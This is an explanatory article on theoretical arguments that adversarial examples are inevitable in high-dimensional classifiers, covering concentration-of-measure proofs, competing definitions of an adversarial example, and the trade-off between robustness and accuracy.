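# Theoretical arguments that adversarial examples are inevitable in high-dimensional classifiers

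## What an adversarial example is and what "inevitable" means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "malicious" or "legitimate" for a file, or the name of an animal for a photograph. Attackers have mostly overcome defences so far, and *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) lists many that quickly failed against new attacks. That record led Shafahi, Huang and other theorists to ask whether the flaw can be removed, or whether every classifier that works on inputs with very many dimensions must have it. Their answers conflict, partly because "adversarial example" has three formal definitions in this literature and "inevitable" has at least four meanings.

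### The first reports

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They searched for the smallest change to each photograph that would make AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, give it a label they had chosen. In their best-known illustration, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The average change was 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

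Random noise as large as an adversarial change rarely makes a classifier err. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, aimed at one small network, made it misclassify every digit, while random noise more than four times as large made it misclassify only 4.3 per cent. So the direction of a change matters far more than its size. The changes can also fool a network they weren't aimed at. They trained two networks on separate halves of the data, aimed changes at one and enlarged them to 0.1 per pixel. The other network misclassified 43 per cent of the altered digits, against 2.7 per cent with random noise of the same size.

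Computer security researchers had already found a similar weakness in simpler classifiers. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) altered a handwritten "3" until a simple classifier labelled it "7". They limited the total change to about 2.5 per cent of the maximum total brightness of a 784-pixel image. They also attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords. Adding five to ten keywords made a linear version of the detector miss almost every malicious file. Dalvi and colleagues had fooled linear spam filters with a few well-chosen edits in 2004, according to the history in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020). The weakness is therefore older than deep networks and does not depend on them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy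 (2014) stressed this point in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in response to readers who took the weakness for a defect of deep learning.

### Inputs as points, and how far apart they are

An MNIST digit is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so it can be represented as a point in a space with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel value. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a point in 3,072 dimensions. A classifier divides the space into regions, one for each label, and the surface where two regions meet is the decision boundary. An adversarial example is a point just across the boundary from an input that the classifier labels correctly.

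The attack of Biggio and colleagues shows how an input can be moved across a classifier's decision boundary. Their classifier computes a score and labels the input malicious if the score is positive and legitimate if it is negative. The attacker finds the direction in which the score falls fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats. If a step leads too far from the starting point, the attacker moves back to the edge of the permitted region and continues from there.

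Deciding whether a change goes "too far" requires a measure of distance. For example, changing a four-pixel image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) raises the first pixel by 0.3, lowers the third by 0.4, and leaves the other two unchanged.

- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², which is 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel: 0.4.
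- The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that changed: 2. For strings of bits the usual name is Hamming distance, and 10110 and 10011 are at Hamming distance 2 because they differ in the third and fifth places.

These measures can differ greatly when an image has many pixels. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, an ℓ2 distance of 2.8 and an ℓ0 distance of 784. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in all three. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used all three in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but acknowledged that none tracks human perception exactly.

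The perturbation set is the collection of changes the attacker can make. Usually it contains every change of length at most ε in the chosen distance, and ε is called the attacker's budget. Other sets are possible. Biggio and colleagues let their attacker add keywords to a PDF but not remove them, since removing an object tends to corrupt the file. With a large enough budget, the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable is trivially true. If the attacker can change each pixel by 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, every image can be turned into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell which class it came from.

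### Accuracy under attack

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right whatever allowed change the attacker makes, so one successful change is enough to lose an input. In symbols, for a classifier f, inputs x with labels y, and a perturbation set S:

robust accuracy of f = Pr over (x, y) [ f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S ]

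A classifier's standard accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy under attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network to 99.2 per cent standard accuracy. A single-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4 per cent.

They also wrote the contest between designer and attacker as a single expression, which most later work has adopted:

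min over f of E over (x, y) [ max over δ in S of L(f, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets worse, and E is the average over inputs. The expression is read from the outside in. The designer first picks a single f to handle every input and every change, and then the attacker, who can study f, picks the worst allowed δ for each input separately. If L is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the designer is minimizing one minus the robust accuracy. Whether this order leaves the defender at a lasting disadvantage is disputed.

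Adversarial training tries to make a classifier robust by training it on attacked inputs. For each batch, the trainer runs an attack on the current network, replaces the inputs with the altered versions while keeping the original labels, and updates the network to classify them better. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a version on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and returns to the permitted region whenever it leaves it. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, their network reached 95.2 per cent standard accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3 per cent standard accuracy and 45.8 per cent robust accuracy, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps).

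That last number is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because nobody can try every δ in S. Researchers instead run the best attack they have and report the accuracy that remains. The same CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1 per cent against a one-step attack, 50.0 per cent against seven steps and 45.8 per cent against twenty, and a stronger attack might lower the score further. Nine years later, accuracies have improved, but robust accuracy is still well below standard accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models with ordinary ones. Its models that defend CIFAR-10 at the same budget have standard accuracies of 82 to 94 per cent and robust accuracies of 27 to 64 per cent against AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks.

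### Three definitions

The formula for robust accuracy compares f(x + δ) with y, the label of the input before the attacker touched it. That is a choice, and theorists have made it differently. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the options by writing c(x) for the true label of x and x′ for the altered input. The altered input is adversarial

- under the prediction-change definition, if f(x′) ≠ f(x): the classifier's output has changed;
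- under the corrupted-instance definition, if f(x′) ≠ c(x): the output differs from the original input's true label;
- under the error-region definition, if f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the output is wrong by the altered input's own true label.

For photographs and tiny changes, the difference between the definitions seems to matter little. If the classifier was right about x and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, then f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label and the definitions agree. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, judge that both conditions come close enough to holding in practice.

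They need not hold in a theorem, and a toy case adapted from one that Diochnos and colleagues analysed shows the difference. Inputs are strings of 200 random bits. The true rule c labels a string positive when four particular bits are all 1, and negative otherwise.

Suppose first that f is exactly this rule. Flipping one of the four bits in a positive string changes the output of f to negative, so the new string is adversarial under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Yet negative is the correct label for the new string. Under the error-region definition, f has no adversarial examples at any budget because it makes no errors.

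Now suppose f has learned an overly strict rule that requires those four bits and 96 others. (FIND-S, a classic learning algorithm, often learns overly long rules like this.) A typical random string has about half of the hundred bits on, and both rules label it negative. To make f output positive, the attacker must switch on the missing fifty or so, so f is very robust by the first two definitions. To make f wrong, the attacker only has to switch on whichever of the four true bits are off. The string is then truly positive, but f still labels it negative because dozens of the other bits are off. For such a string, this takes at most four flips, and two on average.

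So the definitions can differ in either direction, and results that rest on different ones may only seem to conflict. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the error-region definition, so its limits apply to classifiers that already have some minimum error rate. Shafahi and colleagues compare the classifier's output on the altered input with the original input's class, which lets their result cover a perfect classifier too. (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list this definition under prediction change, which makes no difference for inputs the classifier originally got right.) But if a perfect classifier has an adversarial example in this sense, the altered input belongs to another class, and the vulnerability reflects how close the classes are.

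All three definitions also ask only whether a bad x′ exists within the budget. An attacker with limited computing power might never find it.

### Four senses of "inevitable"

A claim that adversarial examples are inevitable leaves two things open: how many inputs are vulnerable, and which classifiers have the flaw.

The weaker claim about inputs is that at least one is vulnerable. One vulnerable photograph in a million is enough to make this true, so it holds for any classifier without perfect robust accuracy. The stronger claim is that most inputs are vulnerable. Diochnos and colleagues proved a result of this kind for uniformly random strings of n bits: if a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of them, an attacker who may flip roughly 1.17√n bits can make it wrong on half. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips.

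The strongest claim of inevitability covers every possible classifier, including functions that no computer could store and no training method would produce. A single robust function refutes it, even if nobody knows how to build one. The weaker claim covers every classifier that people can find with real data, real training methods and finite computing, so it can be true even if robust classifiers exist. In *Can We Rely on AI?*, Higham (2023) describes a theorem of roughly this type by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, in which any way of training a neural network of fixed architecture must leave cases of inaccuracy or instability. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić note in their title that stable networks exist. Mahloujifar and colleagues draw the same distinction, warning that a robust classifier might be infeasible to learn even if their measurements allow it to exist. Some results fall in between,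 such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which concerns most networks of one type.

Evidence against one version of the claim may not count against another. A CIFAR-10 model that still classifies 64 per cent of its inputs correctly under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 is evidence against the claim that every classifier is vulnerable on most inputs at that budget, unless a stronger attack lowers the figure. It does not refute the claim that every classifier is vulnerable on some inputs, and it gives no evidence about larger budgets.

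Some theorists argue from geometry that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region of non-negligible size, including the region where a classifier errs. Others argue that on some tasks a classifier can gain robust accuracy only by giving up standard accuracy. A third group attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a small change to the input. Defenders of robust classification reply that real classes may occupy tiny regions that are far apart, in which case robust classifiers exist. Some researchers accept that robust classifiers exist but argue that learning one takes far more data or computation than learning an ordinary classifier.

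## The geometric argument: most points lie near an error

Geometric arguments start from the input space and require few assumptions about the classifier, so their main conclusions do not depend on its design or how long it was trained.

### High-dimensional spheres are nearly all equator

The surface of a sphere is the clearest case. For a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. Any direction can be chosen as north, and a point's height is its coordinate in that direction. On an ordinary globe, every height from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so the band within 0.088 of the equator holds 8.8 per cent of the surface. In 500 dimensions, heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.045, and the same band holds 95 per cent. In 50,000 dimensions,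 a band a tenth as wide holds that much.

The choice of north was arbitrary, so the same is true of every equator on the sphere.

Suppose the southern half of a high-dimensional unit sphere is red. Nearly all northern points lie just above the equator, so they are close to red points. In 1,000 dimensions, all but about 0.08 per cent of the sphere is either red or within 0.1 of red. This is an example of concentration of measure, the property that almost all points lie close to any set of non-negligible size.

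The word "any" needs a proof, because the red points could form some other shape. The proof comes from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem giving the least amount by which a set of given size must grow when every point within distance ε joins it. The name goes back to the classical fact that, of all closed surfaces around a given volume, the sphere has the smallest area. The version for the surface of a sphere is due to the mathematician Paul Lévy: among sets that cover half the surface, the hemisphere grows least. Scattered patches have more edge than one solid hemisphere, so they spread faster. Shafahi and colleagues combine Lévy's result with an estimate of how fast a hemisphere grows. If a set A covers at least half the sphere, then

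share of the sphere within ε of A ≥ 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

where ε is a distance along the surface. The subtracted term shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions rises.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used a simple task to check the geometry against trained networks. Half of the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other half lie on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Any cut-off between 1 and 1.3 on the distance from the centre separates the two perfectly. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

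They then attacked the classifier, putting the point back on its original sphere after each step so that its true label stayed the same and it remained a possible input for the task. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error that the attack found was 0.18 away on average. By contrast, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Concentration explains this distance too, because nearly all points on the sphere lie near the equator relative to any given point, about √2 (1.41) away from it. Errors too rare to show up in 20 million samples were therefore much closer to a typical point than its nearest neighbour in a large sample.

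A second, simpler network shows how this can happen. It computes the sum α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀², where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation, and classifies the point as belonging to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It classifies every point correctly exactly when every α is between 0.59 (which is 1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, it too made no errors on 20 million test points, yet more than 300 of its 500 α's were outside that range. For a random point on the inner sphere, each z² is about 1/500, so the sum is roughly the average of the α's, and the faulty values cancel out. An attacker can shift the point towards the axes whose α is too large until the sum passes 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on unlimited data, every α fell within the range and the adversarial examples vanished.

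They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If its accuracy on the inner sphere is p, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For 99 per cent accuracy, it is about 2.33.

The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality. Of all error regions of a given size on a sphere, a single round cap around a pole is the farthest from a typical point, so the distance to the cap is an upper limit for the others. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1 per cent of the surface starts at about 78 degrees north. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, it starts at a height of 2.33/√500, or 0.10, which is 6 degrees north, because so little of the surface is higher up. Most points lie near the equator,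 so on average they are about 0.10 from the cap. In 50,000 dimensions the distance is about 0.01.

Greater accuracy increases the average distance to the nearest error only slowly. At 500 dimensions, raising that distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Even for a classifier that errs once in 10 million inputs, the average distance is at most about 0.23.

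Sixty networks were trained, using three designs and anywhere from a thousand to unlimited training points. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, its errors were about as far from typical points as this limit allows for that error rate. A network with 29 million parameters did no better than the simple one with the α's. So on this task, a designer can move errors farther from typical points only by reducing the error rate.

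The limit does not constrain a classifier with no errors, because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the work as proving that even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples here, but the theorem does not show this, and the simple network with unlimited data is a counterexample to their claim.

### A proof that covers perfect classifiers

Shafahi and colleagues prove a theorem for the sphere that holds for any classifier with any number of classes, even one that makes no mistakes. The proof takes five steps.

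1. Choose a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. There is always at least one.
2. The rest of the sphere, where the classifier outputs some other label, covers at least half. By the isoperimetric inequality, the points within ε of that other region cover all but a fraction √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
3. A member of class c is safe only if the classifier labels it c and every point within ε of it also gets the label c. So the safe members all lie in the small leftover fraction.
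4. Members of c may crowd into some parts of the sphere. Let V be the class's peak density relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. The chance that a random member falls in the leftover fraction is then at most V times the size of that fraction.
5. Hence a random member of class c is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε, with probability at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

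With 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the leftover fraction is 0.42 per cent. If the class is spread evenly over the sphere, V is 1, and at least 99.6 per cent of its members are misclassified or vulnerable. With V = 10 the guarantee falls to 95.8 per cent, and with V = 100 to 57.6 per cent. Above about V = 236 it is negative, so it gives no information about how many members are vulnerable. A class spread evenly over 1/236 of the sphere, for example, has V = 236.

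For a fixed V, the guarantee gets much stronger as the number of dimensions grows. At 10,000 dimensions and the same ε, V could exceed 10²¹ before the bound became vacuous. However, V might also rise with the number of dimensions, and most of the dispute about the theorem is over how fast it rises for real data.

The proof holds for any shape of decision boundary, so a designer cannot move the boundary away from most members of a class that is spread out. Giving one class more than half of the sphere protects that class at the expense of the others. Shafahi and colleagues also considered a classifier that may answer "don't know". It could avoid wrong labels by labeling only a tiny part of the space, but an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region, which may do almost as much harm.

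### From the sphere to images

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube. This complicates the proof, because the shape that grows least on a cube depends on the size of the set and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues got around the problem by starting from Gaussian space, where each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve. The shape that grows least in this space is known to be a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

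To get from there to the cube, replace each coordinate by its percentile, so that a value of 0 becomes 0.5 and a value of 2.33 becomes 0.99. Percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a random Gaussian point turns into a random point of the cube. The conversion also shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. Any two points that were close in the Gaussian space are even closer in the cube, and a set therefore grows at least as fast in the cube as the Gaussian inequality requires. The rest of the proof is the same as on the sphere. For a class that takes up at most half of the cube according to the classifier, the probability that a random member is misclassified or vulnerable to a change of ℓ2 length ε is at least

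1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the class's peak density, which is 1 for an even spread. The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues went back to the proof and found that this was a typo, and the corrected bound is weaker.

If U = 1, at least 99.3 per cent of the class is either misclassified or vulnerable to a change of length 1. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, so this bound is the same for larger images, where a change of length 1 alters each value less. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 0.018 per value, or fewer than five of the 255 brightness steps. Spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it is less than one step per value.

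The bound depends heavily on U, though. A class with U = 1 contains every possible arrangement of pixel values in equal measure, so nearly all of its members look like television static. If every pixel of a class instead stays within half of the brightness range, U is at least 2ⁿ. The bound is then vacuous until the change reaches about 0.47 per pixel, which is almost enough to turn every image the same grey. The proof is still valid in that case, but it doesn't guarantee that a change small enough to be useful to an attacker exists.

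To show only that some member of the class is vulnerable, Shafahi and colleagues need a weaker assumption, that the class occupies a volume of at least ½ · exp(−πε²). That is 2.2 per cent of the cube for ε = 1 and less than two millionths for ε = 2. The reasoning is similar. If extending the class by ε in all directions produces a region that covers more than half of the cube, that region must include points that the classifier labels differently. They also give versions for other distances, which are much weaker when the attacker's limit applies to each pixel separately.

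### Any space in which measure concentrates

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a result for any space with a distance and a probability distribution, not only spheres and cubes. It uses the concentration function α(b), which is the largest share of the probability that can lie more than a distance b from a set that has at least half of the probability. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly towards zero as b grows.

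Their theorem shows that if a classifier's ordinary error rate is greater than α(b), an attacker with budget b can cause an error on more than half of all inputs. An additional budget b₂ raises that share to at least 1 − α(b₂).

The proof of the first part is by contradiction. Suppose the points within b of an error had at most half of the probability. The remaining points, all farther than b from any error, would then have at least half, so extending them by b would reach everything except a share of at most α(b). The error region is larger than α(b), so it would overlap this extension. Some remaining point would then be within b of an error, which is a contradiction. For the second part, the points within b of an error have more than half of the probability, so extending them by b₂ reaches all but a share of at most α(b₂).

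On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, a classifier that gets 1 per cent of points wrong has an error within 0.091 of more than half of all points, and within 0.182 of 99 per cent of them. In 100,000 dimensions, both distances are a tenth as large. Gilmer and colleagues' exact inequality gives somewhat smaller distances. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are worse, but their theorem applies wherever α(b) can be bounded, even if nobody knows which shape grows least.

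In a normal Lévy family, α(b) is at most k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n) for some constants k₁ and k₂, so the required budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The sphere, the cube and Gaussian space are all normal Lévy families once their distances are suitably scaled. So is any space of inputs made of n independent parts, if distance is the number of parts that differ. Mahloujifar and colleagues suspect that natural spaces are more likely than not to be normal Lévy families. Almost every input will still be near an error even if the initial error rate falls as the dimension rises, as long as it falls no faster than some power of 1/n.

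Independence is a strong condition, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. The theorem does not establish whether photographs form a concentrated space, a question Mahloujifar and colleagues left for later work.

Another space on their list is the special orthogonal group, the set of all rotations in d dimensions. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, Daniely (2025) used an isoperimetric inequality on this set to show that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. His result for networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, holds for any fixed number of layers and any width. The proof assumes random weights, so it does not cover trained networks.

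### Images from a smooth generator

The theorems for the sphere and the cube are strongest when a class is spread evenly over its space, but photographs are not. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) instead assume that images come from a generator, a function that turns a list of d independent bell-curve numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. Neural networks that produce realistic images in this way already existed. The generator must also be smooth, so that a small change to the latent vector causes only a small change to the image. In the simplest case, two latent vectors at distance t produce images at most L · t apart, for some constant L.

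Any classifier of images also divides up the latent space, because each latent vector produces an image and each image receives a label. The latent space is Gaussian, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to it directly. Most latent vectors are close to one whose image gets a different label, and smoothness guarantees that the two images are also close. If no label takes up more than half of the images, the share of images that a change of length η can move to another label is at least

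1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L this is 83 per cent. Whether 2L is a small change depends on d, because Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length matches that of the latent vectors, about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is about 20 per cent of an image's length if d is 100, and 2 per cent if d is 10,000. So the change is small only if the generator is smooth and has many latent dimensions.

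The generator can produce the altered image, so a defender cannot catch it by rejecting images that look unnatural. Attackers who may also use images outside the generator's range can do at least as well, but they may not do much better against a careful designer. From any classifier, Fawzi and colleagues construct another that gives each input the label the original assigns to the nearest image in the generator's range. The new classifier's robustness to arbitrary changes is at least half the original's robustness to changes within that range.

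The theorem also explains why one change can fool two classifiers, as Szegedy and colleagues found with networks trained on different halves of MNIST. If two classifiers agree on nearly all images and neither labels too many as "cat", then at least half of all images are ones that both label as something else. By the same inequality, nearly every image that both label "cat" is close to one of these, and moving there changes both outputs. If the classifiers disagree on a share D of images, the guaranteed share of images with such a change falls by 2D. With 5 per cent disagreement and a change of 2L, at least 73 per cent of images have a single change that fools both.

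The inequality applies to any function that assigns labels to images, including human judgement. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if people are robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and high-dimensional. Either robust vision is impossible or photographs do not meet the theorem's conditions. The second seems more likely, because most people find it hard to imagine a tiny change that would make them see a cat as an aeroplane.

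Measurements by Fawzi and colleagues suggest that the theorem explains only part of the weakness of real classifiers. They trained a generator with 100 latent variables on CIFAR-10 and estimated its smoothness. For at least a quarter of the images, the theorem then guaranteed an adversarial change no longer than 10 per cent of the image's length. Attacks on the most vulnerable quarter of images for real networks needed changes of only 0.02 per cent with ordinary training and 0.2 per cent with adversarial training. The theorem's limit was therefore 50 to 500 times larger than the changes the attacks needed. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that their smoothness estimate makes the limit too loose. Even so, classifiers could become much more robust before reaching this limit.

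### Which classifiers each theorem covers

A classifier without errors would escape only some of the theorems, because they rely on different definitions of an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues use the error-region definition, which exempts perfect classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues do not use that definition, and neither do Fawzi and colleagues, who count any change in the output as an adversarial example.

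| Theorem | Inputs | Must the classifier already make errors? | What weakens the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread on a sphere | Yes | A very low error rate |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes on a sphere or in a cube | No | A high peak density |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Yes | An error rate below the concentration function |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Images from a smooth generator | No | A generator that is not smooth or has few latent numbers |

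The proof requires the classifier to make some errors, which is a mild condition in practice because classifiers of photographs do make mistakes. Mahloujifar and colleagues add that the same proof works if another unwanted event, such as a change in the output, replaces the error, so it can also cover a perfect classifier.

The theorems that cover perfect classifiers are limited in a different way, because a perfect classifier is vulnerable only where the classes themselves are close together. Classes will be close together if they are spread evenly through a cube or produced by a very smooth generator, but it is much less clear that images of cats and aeroplanes are.

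### Why random noise misses the errors

Random noise rarely causes errors, even when almost every input lies close to one, because of concentration of measure. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest path from an input to the decision boundary, just as a random point on the sphere is almost on the equator. A random step of length δ therefore changes the input's distance to the boundary by only about δ/√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55, so if the boundary is flat, random noise must be about 55 times as long as the smallest adversarial change to cross it even one time in six.

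In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) turned this into a precise bound. Suppose that an input is at distance ε from a flat boundary, and draw a random change evenly from a ball of radius δ around it, where δ is at least ε. The probability that the change crosses the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For 3,072 dimensions, this is about 1 in 10 million with noise of up to ten times the attacker's change, and below 1 in 10²⁷ with noise of up to five times that change.

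They tested the idea on networks that each learned to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. In the typical pair of classes, their attack fooled the network on 90 per cent of test images. They also tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images. At least one of the 2,000 caused an error for only 2.6 per cent of the images when the changes were up to five times as long as the attacker's, and for 41 per cent when they were up to ten times as long. The second figure is far more than the flat-boundary formula allows, so either the boundaries of these networks bend towards the images or the attack did not find the shortest change. The contrast was sharper on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with networks that take about 150,000 values per image. Attacks succeeded on 94 per cent of images for one network and 97 per cent for another, while random changes of up to ten times the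 length fooled the two networks on only 2.5 and 1.4 per cent of those images.

A very simple classifier can be accurate, vulnerable to attack and resistant to noise all at once. In one example, two classes are spread evenly inside two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart, and the classifier divides the space midway between the centres. In two or three dimensions, the balls would overlap almost completely and the classifier would do little better than guessing. In 10,000 dimensions, the formulas of Sutton and colleagues give it an error rate below 1 in 500,000, because nearly all of each ball lies close to the flat slice through its centre. Nearly every input is therefore about 0.05 from the boundary, and an attacker who can move inputs by 0.1 can fool the classifier on almost all of them. A random change of length 0.5 fools it at most 0.4 per cent of the time.

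Random testing is therefore a poor way to look for adversarial examples in high dimensions. Sutton and colleagues point out that checking a classifier by adding noise to an input may take exponentially many samples in the dimension before finding a single error. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training on images with heavy random noise also barely reduced vulnerability to attack, and it reduced accuracy a lot.

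Random noise can cause errors if inputs lie close enough to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues describe a case in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, and the chance that random noise causes an error stays above a fixed level in every dimension. A designer would notice this weakness in ordinary testing. The weakness is hidden when a small gap separates the inputs from the boundary, wide enough to stop random noise but not an attacker who knows which direction to change the input.

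## The trade-off argument: accuracy bought at the cost of robustness

Accuracy and robustness improve together on the two-spheres task of Gilmer and colleagues, but on other tasks the most accurate classifier is easy to attack, and a more robust one makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. More training data cannot remove this conflict, which would remain even if the designer knew the exact probability of every input-label pair.

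The argument grew out of experiments by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They found that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, lowered standard accuracy with the full training sets and helped mainly when training images were scarce. The drop was puzzling because attacked inputs give the network extra, deliberately confusing examples, which might be expected to raise accuracy. The researchers then built a simple task to show why the drop might happen.

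### One strong feature and many weak ones

The task has two equally common classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, or features:

- The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The first feature alone gives the right label 95 per cent of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that outputs the sign of this average is right 99.87 per cent of the time, without using the first feature.

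An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can change every feature by up to 0.06. If the label is +1, the attacker lowers every weak feature by 0.06, and if it is −1, the attacker raises them all by that much. This moves the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the classifier is wrong 99.87 per cent of the time. Each change is only 6 per cent of a feature's standard deviation, but the changes all push the average in the same direction, while the random variation in the features mostly cancels out.

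The same attacker cannot change the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1, with a budget below 1. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore has 95 per cent standard and robust accuracy at any such budget.

### Why no classifier can have both

The averaging classifier may simply rely too much on fragile features, an objection that *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) considers. A cleverer classifier might combine x₁ with the weak features and keep the advantages of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If p is at least 0.5 and less than 1, and the attacker's ℓ∞ budget is at least 2η, then any classifier with a standard error rate of at most e has

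robust accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

The proof works because the attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class. An input is "mixed" if x₁ indicates one label and the weak features come from the other label's distribution. The steps below use p = 0.95 and a classifier with 99 per cent standard accuracy.

1. Without an attack, an input is mixed only when x₁ is wrong, which happens for 500 inputs in 10,000. On these inputs the classifier should ignore x₁.
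2. Under attack, the weak features always imitate the wrong class, so an input is mixed whenever x₁ is right. That happens for 9,500 inputs in 10,000, and on these the classifier should follow x₁.
3. Mixed inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so the classifier cannot tell whether an attacker has altered them. It must follow x₁ on the same share of them with and without an attack.
4. The classifier makes at most 100 errors on 10,000 ordinary inputs. It can therefore follow x₁ on at most 100 of the 500 ordinary mixed inputs, or one in five.
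5. It then follows x₁ on at most one in five of the 9,500 attacked mixed inputs and gets at most 1,900 of them right, which is 19 per cent of all inputs.

That leaves the 500 attacked inputs on which x₁ and the weak features both indicate the wrong label. The classifier could get some of these right by contradicting both, but it would then make errors on the far more common ordinary inputs where both are correct. Let s be the share of mixed inputs on which the classifier follows x₁, and t the share of the remaining inputs on which it contradicts both. Its error rate on ordinary inputs is (1 − p)s + pt, and its accuracy under this attack is ps + (1 − p)t. When p is at least 0.5, the accuracy under attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the ordinary error rate, which gives the theorem.

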